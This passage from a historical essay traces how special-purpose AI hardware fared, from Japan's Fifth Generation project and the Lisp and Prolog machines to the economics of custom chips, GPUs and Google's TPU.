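JIPDEC specified that the translation system would handle several languages and 100,000 words. Its output would be 90 percent accurate, with people editing the rest. It would do the whole job, from compiling the text to printing the translation, for at most 30 percent of the cost of human translators. The committee did not say whether the 90 percent referred to words, sentences or meanings, so the figure is hard to score exactly. This ambiguity did not matter in 1992, because ICOT had no translation system to score and listed natural language processing among fields for future work.

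For speech, the planners wanted a typewriter that took dictation with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and corrected its own recognition errors. A second system would hold a natural conversation with a vocabulary of the same size, and a third would tell several hundred speakers apart. Some press accounts added a goal of 95 percent accuracy, but the plan gives no accuracy figure for speech.

People eventually reached these goals with methods that owed little to logic programming. Speech recognition succeeded with a statistical approach. A program estimates from recordings how likely each sound is to belong to each word, and from large amounts of text how likely each word is to follow the ones before it, then picks the most probable sentence. Kita (1992), working at another Japanese laboratory, proposed probabilistic models of this kind in *A Study on Language Modeling for Speech Recognition* the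 same year ICOT finished its machines. By 1997 shoppers could buy dictation programs that ran on ordinary personal computers and had vocabularies well above 10,000 words. A report by NISTEP, a Japanese government institute for science policy, described dictation as already available, although programs still recognised everyday conversation poorly. Dictation therefore arrived about five years after the project's machines, and it didn't need special hardware. Computers could not converse naturally until the language models of the 2020s.

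The translation target took longer to meet. When NISTEP wrote, programs could convey the rough sense of a foreign web page but did badly on complex sentences. Quality rose sharply in the mid-2010s, when developers turned to neural networks, which adjust millions of numerical weights until their output matches a large collection of human translations. Google moved its translation service to this method in 2016. Any date for reaching 90 percent accuracy is a judgement, but sometime between 2016 and the early 2020s seems reasonable for common language pairs, which makes the target roughly 25 to 30 years late. Programs that chose moves by playing out thousands of partly random games met the Go target in the late 2000s.

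These results count against the committee's diagnosis. ICOT delivered most of the speed that the planners had asked for, but translation did not follow. The committee had also named the labour of preparing data and programs as an obstacle, but had ranked it below speed. Later methods avoided that labour by learning from existing text and recordings instead of relying on hand-written rules. They needed far more computing power than ICOT had, but they needed it for numerical calculation, the work that the planners had complained computers were mainly built to do. Graphics processors later supplied that power cheaply.

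The plan's most ambitious hopes were for industry. JIPDEC expected the machines to become the core computers of the 1990s, in every size from personal to large, and asked for the changeover from older models to be managed carefully. It also reported signs that computers might turn farming and fishing into industries efficient enough to make Japan self-sufficient in food. Bibel put the project's economic effect in 1992 at close to zero. Shapiro (1992), whose earlier language had influenced KL1, had hoped commercial applications would be well on their way by then but reported that they were not.

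### The 1992 evaluations and the basic-research defence

ICOT invited foreign researchers to assess the project at a workshop in June 1992. Nearly all of them praised it, but they were not neutral. Clark and Shapiro had designed languages that KL1 drew on. Bibel had shared the vision of ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, since 1979 and conceded that readers might therefore think his judgement biased. Shapiro joked that the workshop resembled psychological warfare by a "Logic Programming Mafia" against the two MITI officials in the audience, with speaker after speaker urging them to extend ICOT's life. The reviewers' criticisms therefore deserve more weight than their praise, because they had good reason to withhold criticism.

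The criticisms were mostly about hardware. Shapiro reported that most speakers thought the machines less important in the long term than the software, and that some called the heavy investment in them a mistake. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, asked whether ICOT had needed to build five models of PIM. Nobody had yet compared PIM with commercial hardware, and Clark thought a comparison might show that adding a few cheap features to a commercial machine would be enough. Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, found the demonstrations well made, but knew of similar work on more conventional computers and did not think the demonstrations showed what ICOT's own system added. Shapiro likewise concluded that the applications proved the approach practical but not superior, partly because ICOT had written them itself. Shapiro thought the people who needed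 such programs should have written them.

Bibel offered the fullest defence of the project and distinguished four ways to judge it. An accountant would check the results against the 1981 targets, a journalist would compare them with public expectations, an economist would look for economic effects, and a scientist would ask how the world differed from one in which the project had never happened. Bibel chose the scientist's way and called the accountant's check "rather meaningless" for a basic research project of this size, while adding that ICOT had met its core milestones. On the economist's test, the project would so far count as a total failure. Bibel also argued that the original report had included a vision of knowledge engineering for political reasons, and that the public had mistaken this vision for the project's final targets.

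The 1981 report gives this defence some support. JIPDEC wrote that finding out early that an approach would not work was as important as success. It wanted ambitious targets because they would stimulate original research, and it allowed the final targets to change during the project. A project with those aims can be worth its cost even if it misses a target.

But the report does not support Bibel's claim about the public's mistake. The translation system, the voice typewriter and the Go player all appear in tables headed "Targets and specifications", most of them with both an interim and a final target. The interim translation system, for example, would handle 5,000 words. JIPDEC itself said people could use the interim targets as "the criteria to evaluate the project by". In 1993, Furukawa's summary gave the committee's goals as a set of hardware and software technologies and a fast prototype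 with a thousand processors, and no longer included translation or speech. The project looks much more successful when judged by that summary than by the original plan.

ICOT's organisation also suggests that it was trying to serve both science and industry. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, pointed out that the project had a fixed ten-year term and that most of its staff were on temporary loan from computer companies. They argued that under those conditions ICOT could not get the most out of both and had to compromise. The defence that ICOT was basic research is therefore a fair judgement of what it became, but it does not make the plan's forecast accurate. A government that had paid for the core computers of the 1990s would have reason to feel that it had received something else.

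Judged by Bibel's own test, the difference it made, the project did best outside Japan. Gaines wrote in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* that the Japanese proposal came as a shock and that Western researchers quickly reoriented their work to match it. Bibel counted the American research consortium MCC, Britain's Alvey programme and the European Community's ESPRIT programme among the project's direct consequences, and Michard called ESPRIT largely a political answer to it. Michard added that policy-makers and companies had regarded logic programming and AI as research toys until the Japanese announcement. All three programmes started before ICOT had a parallel machine to show, so foreign governments were responding to the plan alone. A long-range plan can evidently prompt a great deal of spending even if it is inaccurate.

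### From PIM to ordinary Unix machines

MITI decided to give ICOT's software away, but few people could use it. Large KL1 programs ran properly only on PSI, Multi-PSI or PIM machines, which hardly anyone outside the project had. A version of KL1 for Unix, the operating system of most research workstations, was good enough for learning the language but too slow and limited for large programs. Clark and Shapiro urged ICOT to move KL1 and PIMOS to commercial computers, and Shapiro warned that the software would die without further support.

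Bibel still expected special-purpose machines to win eventually, especially for logic programming, but admitted that stock hardware might be improving too fast for them for now. Furukawa was also optimistic about the hardware, forecasting that by 2000 one large cabinet would hold 500 to 1,000 processors with a combined speed of a billion inferences a second. That would have reached the top of the original range about eight years after the project's machines.

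MITI's follow-on project, which ran for two years from April 1993, focused on software instead. ICOT set out to move KL1 and PIMOS to Unix machines, avoiding features that only one manufacturer's computers had. It planned a single-processor version of the new system, called KLIC, for September 1993, ten times as fast as the earlier Unix version, and a parallel version for the spring of 1994.

KLIC made possible the comparison that Clark had asked for. Kumon and Hatazawa ran small benchmark programs on both systems, including one that reverses a list and the simulation game Life, which makes different demands on a machine than append does. Comparing only PIM with a workstation would have mixed up the quality of the hardware with the quality of the software that translates KL1 for it. To separate the two, they also ran the core of KLIC on a PIM/p, next to ICOT's original KL1 system, so that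 both used the same processor.

Their abstract gives no overall ratio between the two systems, but it reports that when KLIC ran across several machines, its speed depended entirely on the speed of PVM, a general-purpose software package for passing messages. PIM, by contrast, had its own network for passing messages between clusters. Special hardware could therefore still matter for communication between processors, even if ordinary processors ran the language well enough. Kumon and Hatazawa presented these results in December 1994, more than a year and a half after the main project had closed and the money for building inference machines had run out.

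## Lisp machines and the companies that sold them

Unlike ICOT's machines, Lisp machines had to compete with stock hardware for customers. Two companies from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), started in 1980 to sell them, and Texas Instruments and Xerox followed. By early 1993, LMI had gone bankrupt, Texas Instruments and Xerox had left the market, and Symbolics had filed for bankruptcy.

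### What the hardware did for Lisp

The 1977 MIT machine used microcode to read the type labels, or tags, on two items before adding them. *Performance and Evaluation of Lisp Systems* (Gabriel, 1985) explains that Symbolics's main product, the 3600, checked the tags during the addition.

When a program on the 3600 adds 3 and 5, each number fills a 36-bit word, with 32 bits for the value and most of the rest for labels, including the tag that marks it as an integer. The processor checks both tags while it adds the values, so the check adds no time. Both are integers, so it keeps the sum. If either were a floating-point number, the processor would discard the sum and jump to a microcode routine. If either were an integer too long for 32 bits, it would jump to a routine written in Lisp.

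The Sun-2, a workstation with an ordinary Motorola processor, had no circuits for tags. Its Lisp stored the tag in the top eight bits of a 32-bit word. Adding 3 and 5 safely took about ten instructions, compared with one on the 3600. The program had to copy the first number, shift the copy to isolate the tag, compare the tag with the code for an integer, and jump elsewhere if they differed. It then repeated those four steps for the second number, added the two, and checked that the answer still fit.

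A programmer can avoid most of this work by declaring that both variables always hold small integers. The compiler then leaves out the checks, and the addition runs about as fast as it would in an ordinary language. But if the declaration is wrong, the program may produce a wrong answer without warning. The 3600 did not need such declarations.

Handling tags could slow Lisp considerably on stock processors. Gabriel found that a Motorola 68000 ran a small test in C about 1.4 times as fast as a VAX 11/780, a popular minicomputer, but ran Lisp at only about 40 percent of the VAX's speed. He attributed the slowdown to the 68000's difficulty extracting tags.

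Lisp programs also spend much of their time on function calls. Each call puts its arguments and a return address on a stack, a region of memory where the last item added is the first removed. The 3600 kept the top of the stack in two fast buffers, and its call instruction checked the number of arguments and set up the new function's workspace. Gabriel's Tak test makes 63,609 calls and does little else. It took 0.60 seconds on a 3600 and 1.44 on a Sun-2, or about 9 and 23 microseconds per call. LMI's Lambda could also compile a Lisp function directly into microcode. This cut the Lambda's time on Tak from 1.60 seconds to 0.19, but to get that speed, customers had to add declarations and give up some features of the language.

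In Lisp, a program called a garbage collector finds memory that the running program can no longer reach and frees it, so programmers do not have to. The collector must follow every pointer (a stored memory address), and tags mark which words are pointers. Symbolics added instructions that only the collector used. On Gabriel's Boyer test, a small theorem prover that creates about 226,000 list cells, garbage collection took 2.9 seconds on the 3600 and 15 seconds on the Sun-2. Memory size and tuning also affect these times, so the hardware does not account for the whole gap.

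The other attraction was having a computer to oneself. Symbolics co-founder Dan Weinreb recalled that fifteen researchers at the MIT laboratory had shared a machine with two megabytes of memory (*Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*). In Gabriel's results, a single-user 3600 ran the Boyer benchmark as fast as a DEC-20, a large shared computer. The Lisp machines were noisy, so Tom Knight, who designed the MIT version, planned to keep them in another room and switch, say, four of them among twenty offices.

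### The forecast behind the business

Symbolics and LMI needed developers to write AI programs in Lisp, and they needed special hardware to stay ahead of stock hardware at running it. Much of the evidence that people at Symbolics believed this comes from their later recollections. David Moon, a Symbolics engineer, told Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues for their student history, *Symbolics, Inc*, that highly complex software "could safely be assumed to be written in Lisp". Weinreb remembered feeling scorn for anyone who tried to write an expert system in C. An expert system applies rules taken from human specialists to a problem such as choosing an antibiotic, and in the mid-1980s it was the main commercial use of AI.

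*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) collects several forecasts in which analysts and journalists put dates and numbers on the AI market. The table also includes two expectations that Bawden and colleagues recorded at MIT in 1977.

| Claim | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The machine will probably sell for $80,000 (1977) | About $100,000 in LMI's first year | 20 percent too low |
| It will bring new organisations into serious AI research (1977) | About 7,000 Lisp machines installed by 1988 | Came true |
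| AI sales of $2 billion in 1990 (*Financial World*, 1986) | About $400 million | 5 times too high |
| AI sales of $12 billion in 1990 (Arthur D. Little, 1986) | About $400 million | 30 times too high |
| Expert-system sales of $800 million in 1990 (1986) | Part of the same $400 million | At least 2 times too high |
| Special hardware will stay ahead at running Lisp | Ahead in 1985, behind on most tests by the end of 1987 | Missed |
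| Developers will write AI programs in Lisp | Many expert-system firms moved to other languages | Missed |

American prices rose by more than a third between 1977 and 1980, so the MIT group's price forecast was nearly right in real terms. The engineers judged well what they could build and who would want it first. Other people made the large errors a decade later, in their claims about adoption.

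Phillips warns that reputable magazines printed very different figures for the size of the AI market in the same year. But even if actual sales had been three times $400 million, the lowest forecast for the whole market would still have been two-thirds too high. The expert-system forecast started from sales of $74 million in 1985, so sales would have had to grow about 61 percent a year for five years to meet it.

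In 1986 Symbolics signed ten-year leases on offices in Massachusetts and Los Angeles because it expected to keep growing. Its product sales fell by 19 percent the following year, and it had trouble subletting the space.

Noftsker, the company's chief executive, claimed that a programmer would be ten times as productive on a Symbolics machine as on the alternatives. Neither Phillips nor Graylin and colleagues give a measurement that could settle this. But if buyers had seen close to a tenfold gain, the machine would have paid for itself quickly even at $100,000, and they would have had little reason to switch to something cheaper.

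### Machines, prices and sales

Computer History Wiki's *Symbolics* lists four generations of the company's hardware. The first, the LM-2, was a repackaged version of the MIT machine, introduced in 1981. The second, the 3600 family, was built from standard logic chips, and the third used gate arrays, which are partly customised chips. For the fourth, Symbolics put the processor on a chip of its own, called Ivory. It sold Ivory in complete workstations and, by 1989, on boards that plugged into an ordinary Apple Macintosh or Sun computer.

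According to Phillips, the price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in the six years to 1987. Graylin and colleagues put the 1988 price range at $36,000 to $125,000, while a Sun that could run Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000. Xerox had already announced Lisp machines at $9,995 and $15,865 in 1985, so a low price alone was not enough to save them.

The market for dedicated Lisp machines was worth about $200 million in 1986. Symbolics had 58 percent of it, LMI 13 percent, Texas Instruments 12 percent and Xerox 9 percent. In its 1985 annual report Symbolics had set itself the goal of leading the market for AI computers. It met that goal, but the market was about to shrink. Symbolics' revenue had risen steadily until then, and Graylin and colleagues give these figures for the next three years:

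| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Product sales fell by 45 percent in two years while income from training, consulting and other services doubled. Existing customers were evidently still using their machines, but fewer people were buying new ones.

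### Lisp on a Symbolics and on a Sun

Gabriel published the first large set of comparable Lisp speeds in 1985. A later set comes from GigaMos Systems' *Gabriel Benchmarks*, an internal table from the end of 1987. GigaMos had bought what was left of LMI and was developing a new Lisp processor. The times below are in seconds, and those for the 1985 machines exclude garbage collection.

| Computer | Type | Results from | Tak | Boyer |
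|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics 3600 | Lisp machine | 1985 | 0.60 | 11.99 |
| Symbolics 3600 with instruction prefetch | Lisp machine | 1985 | 0.43 | 9.40 |
| LMI Lambda | Lisp machine | 1985 | 1.60 | 31.70 |
| Sun-2 | Stock | 1985 | 1.44 | 31.26 |
| Texas Instruments Explorer II | Lisp machine | 1987 | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| Sun 3/260 | Stock | 1987 | 0.24 | 6.58 |
| Sun 4/260 | Stock, early RISC | 1987 | 0.08 | 3.40 |

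In 1985 the basic 3600 ran the Boyer benchmark 2.6 times as fast as the Sun-2, and an option that fetched instructions in advance raised that to 3.3. But even then a tagged design did not guarantee a lead, since the Lambda, which also had one, was no faster than the Sun unless its owner compiled programs into microcode.

By the end of 1987 the Sun 3/260 was about as fast as the Explorer II, a Lisp machine with a newer processor than the 3600's. The Sun 4/260 was nearly twice as fast as either. Its RISC processor had a small set of simple instructions that ran quickly. Between the two sets of results, the best Sun time on Boyer improved by a factor of nine, and the best time from a commercial Lisp machine by a factor of about 1.6.

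These figures favor the Suns because, as GigaMos noted, the programs on them used full type declarations and so skipped many of the checks that a Lisp machine always makes. GigaMos expected the Suns to take several times as long as the Explorer II under the same conditions. It wanted to sell Lisp machines, but its objection is sound. The 1985 comparison has a similar flaw, since the Sun-2's Lisp was designed to run fast even though this made debugging harder. The Explorer II would have been faster than the Sun 4/260 if checking had slowed the Sun by a factor of 1.8 or more. Special hardware may therefore still have been faster in 1987 for programmers who wanted every operation checked, but it was slower for finished programs with declarations.

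The 3600 also kept a very large lead on the Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing. It took 4.75 seconds, compared with 69 for the Sun 3/260. This is probably partly because the 3600 stored a floating-point number directly in a tagged word, while many Lisps on stock hardware had to allocate new memory for each result. GigaMos's own new processor, the K, ran Boyer in 1.76 seconds, about half the Sun 4/260's time, but a lawsuit over an unrelated matter ended GigaMos before it could build a business around the K.

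### Why the business failed

Weinreb gave most of the blame to workstations and compilers. Sun and its rivals could buy ever faster processors from Motorola and Intel, which spread development costs over many customers, while Symbolics had to pay to develop its own. Programmers also found ways to run Lisp on conventional hardware that were "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes". Gabriel had watched part of this happen during the four years of the benchmark study, when some Lisp systems became two or three times as fast overall, mostly because their developers saw the results and tuned their software. An improvement of that size was enough to cancel the lead that the 3600 had over the Sun-2 in 1985.

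The fall in AI spending probably did not start the decline, but it made it worse. Graylin and colleagues point to the end of funding from the Star Wars missile-defence programme. Weinreb doubted that this programme had paid for many of the machines and thought the loss of DARPA research grants mattered more. Phillips dates the DARPA cuts to the late 1980s and Weinreb dates the backlash against expert systems to around 1988, yet Symbolics' product sales were already falling in fiscal 1987. By then, according to Phillips, everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. Because the machines were durable and only a small group of programmers wanted them, sales could fall even without budget cuts.

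Symbolics was also badly run. It designed its own monitors and laser printers, and in 1987 it spent twice the industry average on research and development. The 3600 was about a year late and the Ivory machines about two. Its chairman, Noftsker, and its president, Brian Sear, fought over strategy until the board forced both out. Investors made the company delay or cut work on a single-chip processor, the project most likely to have lowered its prices.

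But bad management at Symbolics cannot explain why the other three manufacturers failed. LMI at first refused outside investment and grew slowly. Texas Instruments, a large chip maker, could afford to lose money on Lisp machines but still discontinued its Explorer line in 1991. Xerox moved its AI business into a separate company in 1988 and closed it a year later. Knight, who had joined Symbolics, told Phillips that the company would probably have struggled even with better managers.

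Delivering finished software was a more fundamental problem. Symbolics sold machines to people who wrote programs, but it knew that real growth also required customers who would buy a machine to run somebody else's program. Only one software company, the computer-aided design firm ICAD, ever sold a product that ran solely on Symbolics machines. Other developers had good reason not to, since their customers wanted programs that worked with the databases and other software on the computers they already owned, and did not want to pay for a machine that could do little else. Phillips adds that few people in company computing departments knew Lisp, and that very few of the expert systems of the 1980s went into regular use.

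Patrick Winston, a former director of the MIT laboratory, thought Symbolics was doomed from the start because it had ignored this second market. Weinreb disagreed and said the company had talked about it constantly. It even developed a Lisp for personal computers so that customers could write programs on a Symbolics machine and run them elsewhere. That would have helped developers, but Symbolics would have lost the sale of a Lisp machine each time a customer ran a program on a personal computer instead.

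Delivery and cheap workstations together explain most of the outcome. Few people needed a Lisp machine to run finished programs, so the market stayed too small to fund new processors as fast as Motorola's and Intel's sales did. Once workstations ran Lisp well enough, the programmers who made up that market could switch to them. Some kept using Lisp machines. In about 1989, Shortliffe listed 34 Explorers and two Symbolics machines at a Stanford AI laboratory, alongside three Suns for Lisp work. The laboratory did much of its routine computing on 80 Macintoshes, 15 of which contained a Texas Instruments Lisp board.

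Symbolics itself eventually began rewriting its Lisp products in C++. Weinreb had left in 1988 to start a company that made a database for C++ programmers, and the company did well.

### What former users miss, and what survived

Many people who used Lisp machines still think nothing since has matched them. Nearly all the software, including the operating system, was written in Lisp, and for years Symbolics supplied the source code. A programmer could stop a running program, inspect its data, change a function and continue from the same point. About twenty years after leaving Symbolics, Weinreb was working on an airline reservation system in Lisp with modern tools. He wrote, "I really wish I had a Lisp machine again."

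This is good evidence about the software but weak evidence for the special hardware. Phillips reported in 1999 that the Symbolics environment could run in emulation on a DEC Alpha, a stock processor, about as fast as it had ever run on Symbolics' own chips, so users no longer needed a Lisp machine to have it. Nostalgic accounts may also be too favourable, because they come mostly from people who mastered the machine. Graylin and colleagues describe a steep learning curve that put off even experienced developers.

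Several of the ideas spread to ordinary computers. Garbage collection, which Lisp used long before Lisp machines existed, is now standard in Java, C# and many other languages. Weinreb credited Lisp with a large influence on Java and C#, and noted that Patrick Dussud, who had been the leading Lisp expert at Texas Instruments, later directed the Microsoft software that runs C# programs. Bitmapped screens, mice and online manuals with links also became normal, although Xerox and others had developed some of these independently. Stock hardware also came to include tagged addition. The SPARC processor in the Sun 4/260 had an instruction that added two numbers and checked a two-bit tag on each at the same time.

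## How long special-purpose hardware keeps its lead

In 1985 Lisp machines ran Lisp faster than ordinary workstations, but most of that lead was gone by the end of 1987. How long such a lead lasts depends on its size and on how fast ordinary hardware improves.

Suppose a special machine runs its task S times as fast as the stock hardware on sale the same day, and stock hardware gets faster by a fraction g each year. After t years stock hardware is (1 + g)^t times as fast as it was, so it draws level when (1 + g)^t equals S. Taking logarithms gives the length of the lead in years:

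t = ln S ÷ ln(1 + g)

If a special-purpose machine starts out 1.7 times as fast as stock hardware, and stock hardware improves by 50 percent a year, the lead lasts ln 1.7 ÷ ln 1.5 = 0.531 ÷ 0.405, or about 1.3 years. The table gives the lead in years for larger speedups and slower improvement.

| Speedup at launch | Stock improves 50% a year | 22% a year | 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
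| 2 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 11.6 | 29.9 |
| 35 | 8.8 | 17.9 | 46.2 |

A larger speedup keeps its lead longer, but not in proportion to its size. A tenfold speedup is almost six times as large as a 1.7-fold speedup, but its lead lasts only 4.3 times as long. When stock hardware improves more slowly, the leads of all special designs lengthen by the same factor. If g falls from 50 percent to 8 percent, any lead lasts more than five times as long.

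The table counts from the day the machine goes on sale, but designers often compare their plans with the stock hardware they can buy when they start. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) puts the time to develop a new chip at two to three years. If stock hardware gets 50 percent faster each year, it becomes 2.25 times as fast in two years and 3.4 times as fast in three. A design 1.7 times as fast as today's stock hardware would therefore be about 24 percent slower than the stock hardware on sale when it reached the market two years later. To judge a plan for special-purpose hardware, readers need to know which year's stock hardware the promised speedup refers to.

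The formula also applies only if the special machine never improves. If its maker releases new models that are faster by a fraction h each year, the denominator becomes ln((1 + g) ÷ (1 + h)). With a speedup of 1.7, g at 50 percent and h at 30 percent, the lead lasts 3.7 years instead of 1.3, and if h matches g, it never ends. But Symbolics sold too few machines to keep up that pace.

### Special processors for Prolog

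The cleanest measurements of S come from Prolog, the logic language that ICOT started from. In the late 1980s, two groups built Prolog processors and worked out how much speed each special feature had added. ECRC, a research centre owned by European computer companies, developed the KCM (Knowledge Crunching Machine), which Siemens built. A team at Berkeley designed the VLSI-BAM, a single-chip processor. Van Roy (1993), who had written the compiler for one of Berkeley's earlier Prolog machines, collected the results in *1983–1993*.

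A processor running Prolog has to do some unusual work. A variable may point to another variable, which points to a third, so the processor has to follow the chain to find a value. It then has to check the value's type and record any assignment it may need to undo if a rule fails. The KCM's most useful feature, a circuit that chose among 16 next steps according to the types of two items, made programs 23 percent faster. All its Prolog features together made them 1.60 times as fast. On the VLSI-BAM, circuits for branching on a type label made Prolog 19 percent faster and took up 1.6 percent of the chip's active area. The full set of special features, including some support for multiprocessing, took up 10.6 percent of the area and made Prolog 1.70 times as fast.

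A 70 percent gain seems large for a tenth of the chip. Van Roy also compared whole systems by their average speed on five small programs, relative to a 1977 Prolog compiler on a DEC-10.

| Processor | Type | Compiler | Clock | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KCM | Special | KCM-SEPIA | 12.5 MHz | 32 |
| VLSI-BAM | Special | Aquarius | 20 MHz | 72 |
| MIPS R3000 | Stock | Aquarius | 25 MHz | 71 |
| MIPS R3000 | Stock | Parma | 25 MHz | 140 |

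With Berkeley's own Aquarius compiler, the special-purpose VLSI-BAM chip and the stock MIPS chip were about equally fast. The VLSI-BAM did about 1.3 times as much work per clock cycle, but the MIPS chip's faster clock cancelled that out. A different compiler, Parma, then doubled the speed of the same kind of MIPS chip, which was a larger gain than the VLSI-BAM got from all its special circuits.

Parma did better mainly because it worked out more about a program's data before the program ran. It could then omit type checks, as a Lisp compiler does when the programmer declares the variables, so circuits that speed up those checks had less to do. Better compilers therefore shrink S, which the lead formula treats as fixed. Berkeley's own designs benefited in the same way. The VLSI-BAM ran a program in a third of the clock cycles its predecessor needed, and Van Roy credits the compiler.

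The comparison is somewhat unfair to the VLSI-BAM. Its designers planned for a 30 MHz clock and wanted to measure which features were useful, since a university could not hope to match industry on absolute speed. If its speed had risen in line with the clock, it would have scored about 108 at 30 MHz, still well short of 140.

Van Roy warns that the five programs are small, that many developers had tuned their systems to run them, and that the scores do not carry over to large programs. One of the programs only reverses a list of 30 items. Parma's margin over the VLSI-BAM ranged from a factor of 1.2 on that program to 3.0 on another, so the average of 1.9 is unreliable. The stock chip was still faster on all five. But both compilers did worse on large programs unless somebody tuned the code, and special circuits may have helped more there because more of the checks would have remained.

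Hitachi took a cheaper approach, adding 3 percent more hardware to an existing superminicomputer. The modified machine ran Prolog about as fast as a SPARCstation 1+, a stock workstation with little more than half the Hitachi machine's clock speed. By 1990, while ICOT was still building its PIM machines, interest in special Prolog processors was fading. Van Roy (1995) explained that compilers and stock hardware had both improved too quickly for such machines to remain interesting.

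### The twofold rule

A machine that is faster when it goes on sale may still not be fast enough to win customers. Yu wrote in 1996 that only "a twofold or greater improvement in system performance" justifies a switch to incompatible hardware, because companies would not abandon the software they already had. This was Yu's judgement, without data, and Intel had an obvious interest in compatibility. But the rule fits the Prolog machines, since the KCM's 1.60 and the VLSI-BAM's 1.70 are both below two.

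The rule becomes much stricter once design time is included. If stock hardware improves by 50 percent a year, a machine that takes two years to develop has to be 4.5 times as fast as today's stock hardware to be twice as fast as the stock hardware available at launch. If development takes three years, it has to be 6.75 times as fast. Yu expected rapid improvement to continue, and the speed forecast for 2006 works out to 48 percent a year. At that rate, a machine that just meets the twofold rule at launch loses its lead in about 21 months.

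### How many chips a special design must sell

Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, added cost to the calculation. They imagined a buyer who can spend the same money on one special chip or on a series of stock processors, each better than the last. If that money would pay for T years of stock processors, the two choices deliver equal amounts of computing when

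S = ((1 + g)^T − 1) ÷ (T × ln(1 + g))

The right-hand side is the average speed of the stock processors over the T years, relative to their speed at the start. T depends on sales, because the design cost is spread over all the special chips sold. Thompson and Spanuth assumed that designing a special chip costs $30 million on an older manufacturing process, that making either kind of chip costs $50, that fixed costs add another $50 to each stock processor, and that buyers replace stock processors every four years.

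Suppose a manufacturer sells 167,000 special chips. Each costs $230, including a $180 share of the design cost, while a stock processor costs $100. The price of one special chip would buy 2.3 stock processors, which would last 9.2 years if used one after another. If the special chip starts out ten times as fast and stock hardware improves by 48 percent a year, the special chip is faster for the first 5.9 years and slower for the other 3.3. The buyer gets about the same amount of computing over the 9.2 years either way, so 167,000 is the break-even number.

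The table gives the break-even sales for other cases. The figures in the 48 and 8 percent columns are Thompson and Spanuth's, and those in the 22 percent column are calculated with their formula.

| Speedup | Stock improves 48% a year | 22% a year | 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83,000 | 39,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 167,000 | 74,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 280,000 | 81,000 |

If general-purpose processors improve by 48 percent a year, a special-purpose chip with a speedup of 1.7 would need sales of about 2.4 million. That threshold is too high for the Prolog machines, because chip design cost much less in 1990 than in 2018, but they were made in far smaller numbers. ECRC and its member companies received about 50 KCMs, and the manufacturers of ICOT's most popular workstation, the PSI-II, shipped a little over 500.

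The growth rates come from two kinds of data. On a standard test of processor speed, performance rose by 52 percent a year from 1985 to 2005 and by 22 percent a year afterwards. By US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, performance per dollar rose 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, 29 percent from 2004 to 2008 and only 8 percent from 2008 to 2013. The 8 percent figure may be too low, because list prices are a poor guide to what large buyers pay, and 22 percent is probably a safer rate to use. The low-volume thresholds are also rough because, with sales of 27,000, a special chip costs as much as 46 years' worth of stock processors, which is far longer than anyone keeps a chip. Still, it is clear that once stock hardware began improving more slowly, designs that had needed a mass market could recover their costs with sales of tens of thousands of chips.

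Rewriting software for a special-purpose chip can cost more than designing the chip. Thompson and Spanuth estimate the cost at $11 a line, so rewriting a program of 100,000 lines would cost about $1 million. Rewriting Microsoft Office, which has about 45 million lines, would cost around $500 million, more than 16 times the cost of designing the chip. They add that the cost of rewriting also discourages customers from switching back, so a special-purpose design that wins customers tends to keep them.

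### Graphics chips and neural networks

Special-purpose chips became more attractive as general-purpose chips improved more slowly, but there still had to be demand for enormous quantities of the same calculation. Neural networks created that demand. A layer of a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results, once for every output. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that means a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. This operation, called matrix multiplication, is also regular, so a chip can fetch the numbers in advance, and it tolerates low precision, so the multipliers can be small.

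Graphics processors (GPUs) happened to suit this work. Thompson and Spanuth compare an Intel server processor that can do 28 calculations at once with an Nvidia GPU that can do 3,584. The GPU's clock runs at about a third of the speed, so in theory it does roughly 40 to 55 times as many calculations per second. It also moves almost ten times as much data to and from memory per second, though each access takes much longer. Nvidia reported a speedup of more than 35 times on AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images. Nvidia sells GPUs and had reason to pick a favourable case, but even half that speedup would be far more than the gains from Prolog or Lisp hardware.

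GPUs also avoided the sales threshold. People who wanted computer graphics had already paid for the design, and nearly every computer contained a GPU, so AI researchers could buy a special-purpose chip at a mass-market price. But GPUs were hard to program for anything except graphics, and only very determined programmers did so until languages such as Nvidia's CUDA made it easier. The Cell processor from IBM, Sony and Toshiba also had a mass market, in the PlayStation 3 from 2006, but its makers dropped the line three years later, partly because it was so hard to program.

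In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network running on GPUs, won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4 percent, compared with 25.8 percent for the best program the year before. Every later winner up to the time Thompson and Spanuth wrote also used neural networks on GPUs.

Some people had foreseen parts of this. Hooker cites essays from the early 1980s that argued neural networks would need massively parallel hardware, but calls the eventual use of GPUs for neural networks "entirely unimagined". Yu came fairly close in 1996, listing 3D graphics, speech recognition and image recognition as jobs that would need more transistors, but expected Intel to put those transistors on its general-purpose processors. Between 2004 and 2006, researchers published early work on running neural networks on GPUs, so by then the idea was available to anyone writing a ten-year plan.

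### From systolic arrays to Google's TPU

Google built a chip for neural networks alone. In 2013 it estimated that it would have to double its data-centre capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) to avoid that expense, and began using it in 2015.

The core of the TPU is a systolic array, a design that H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1970s. It is called systolic because data moves through the chip like blood pumped by the heart. Each cell in a grid holds one weight. Inputs move across the grid from left to right, and running totals move down it.

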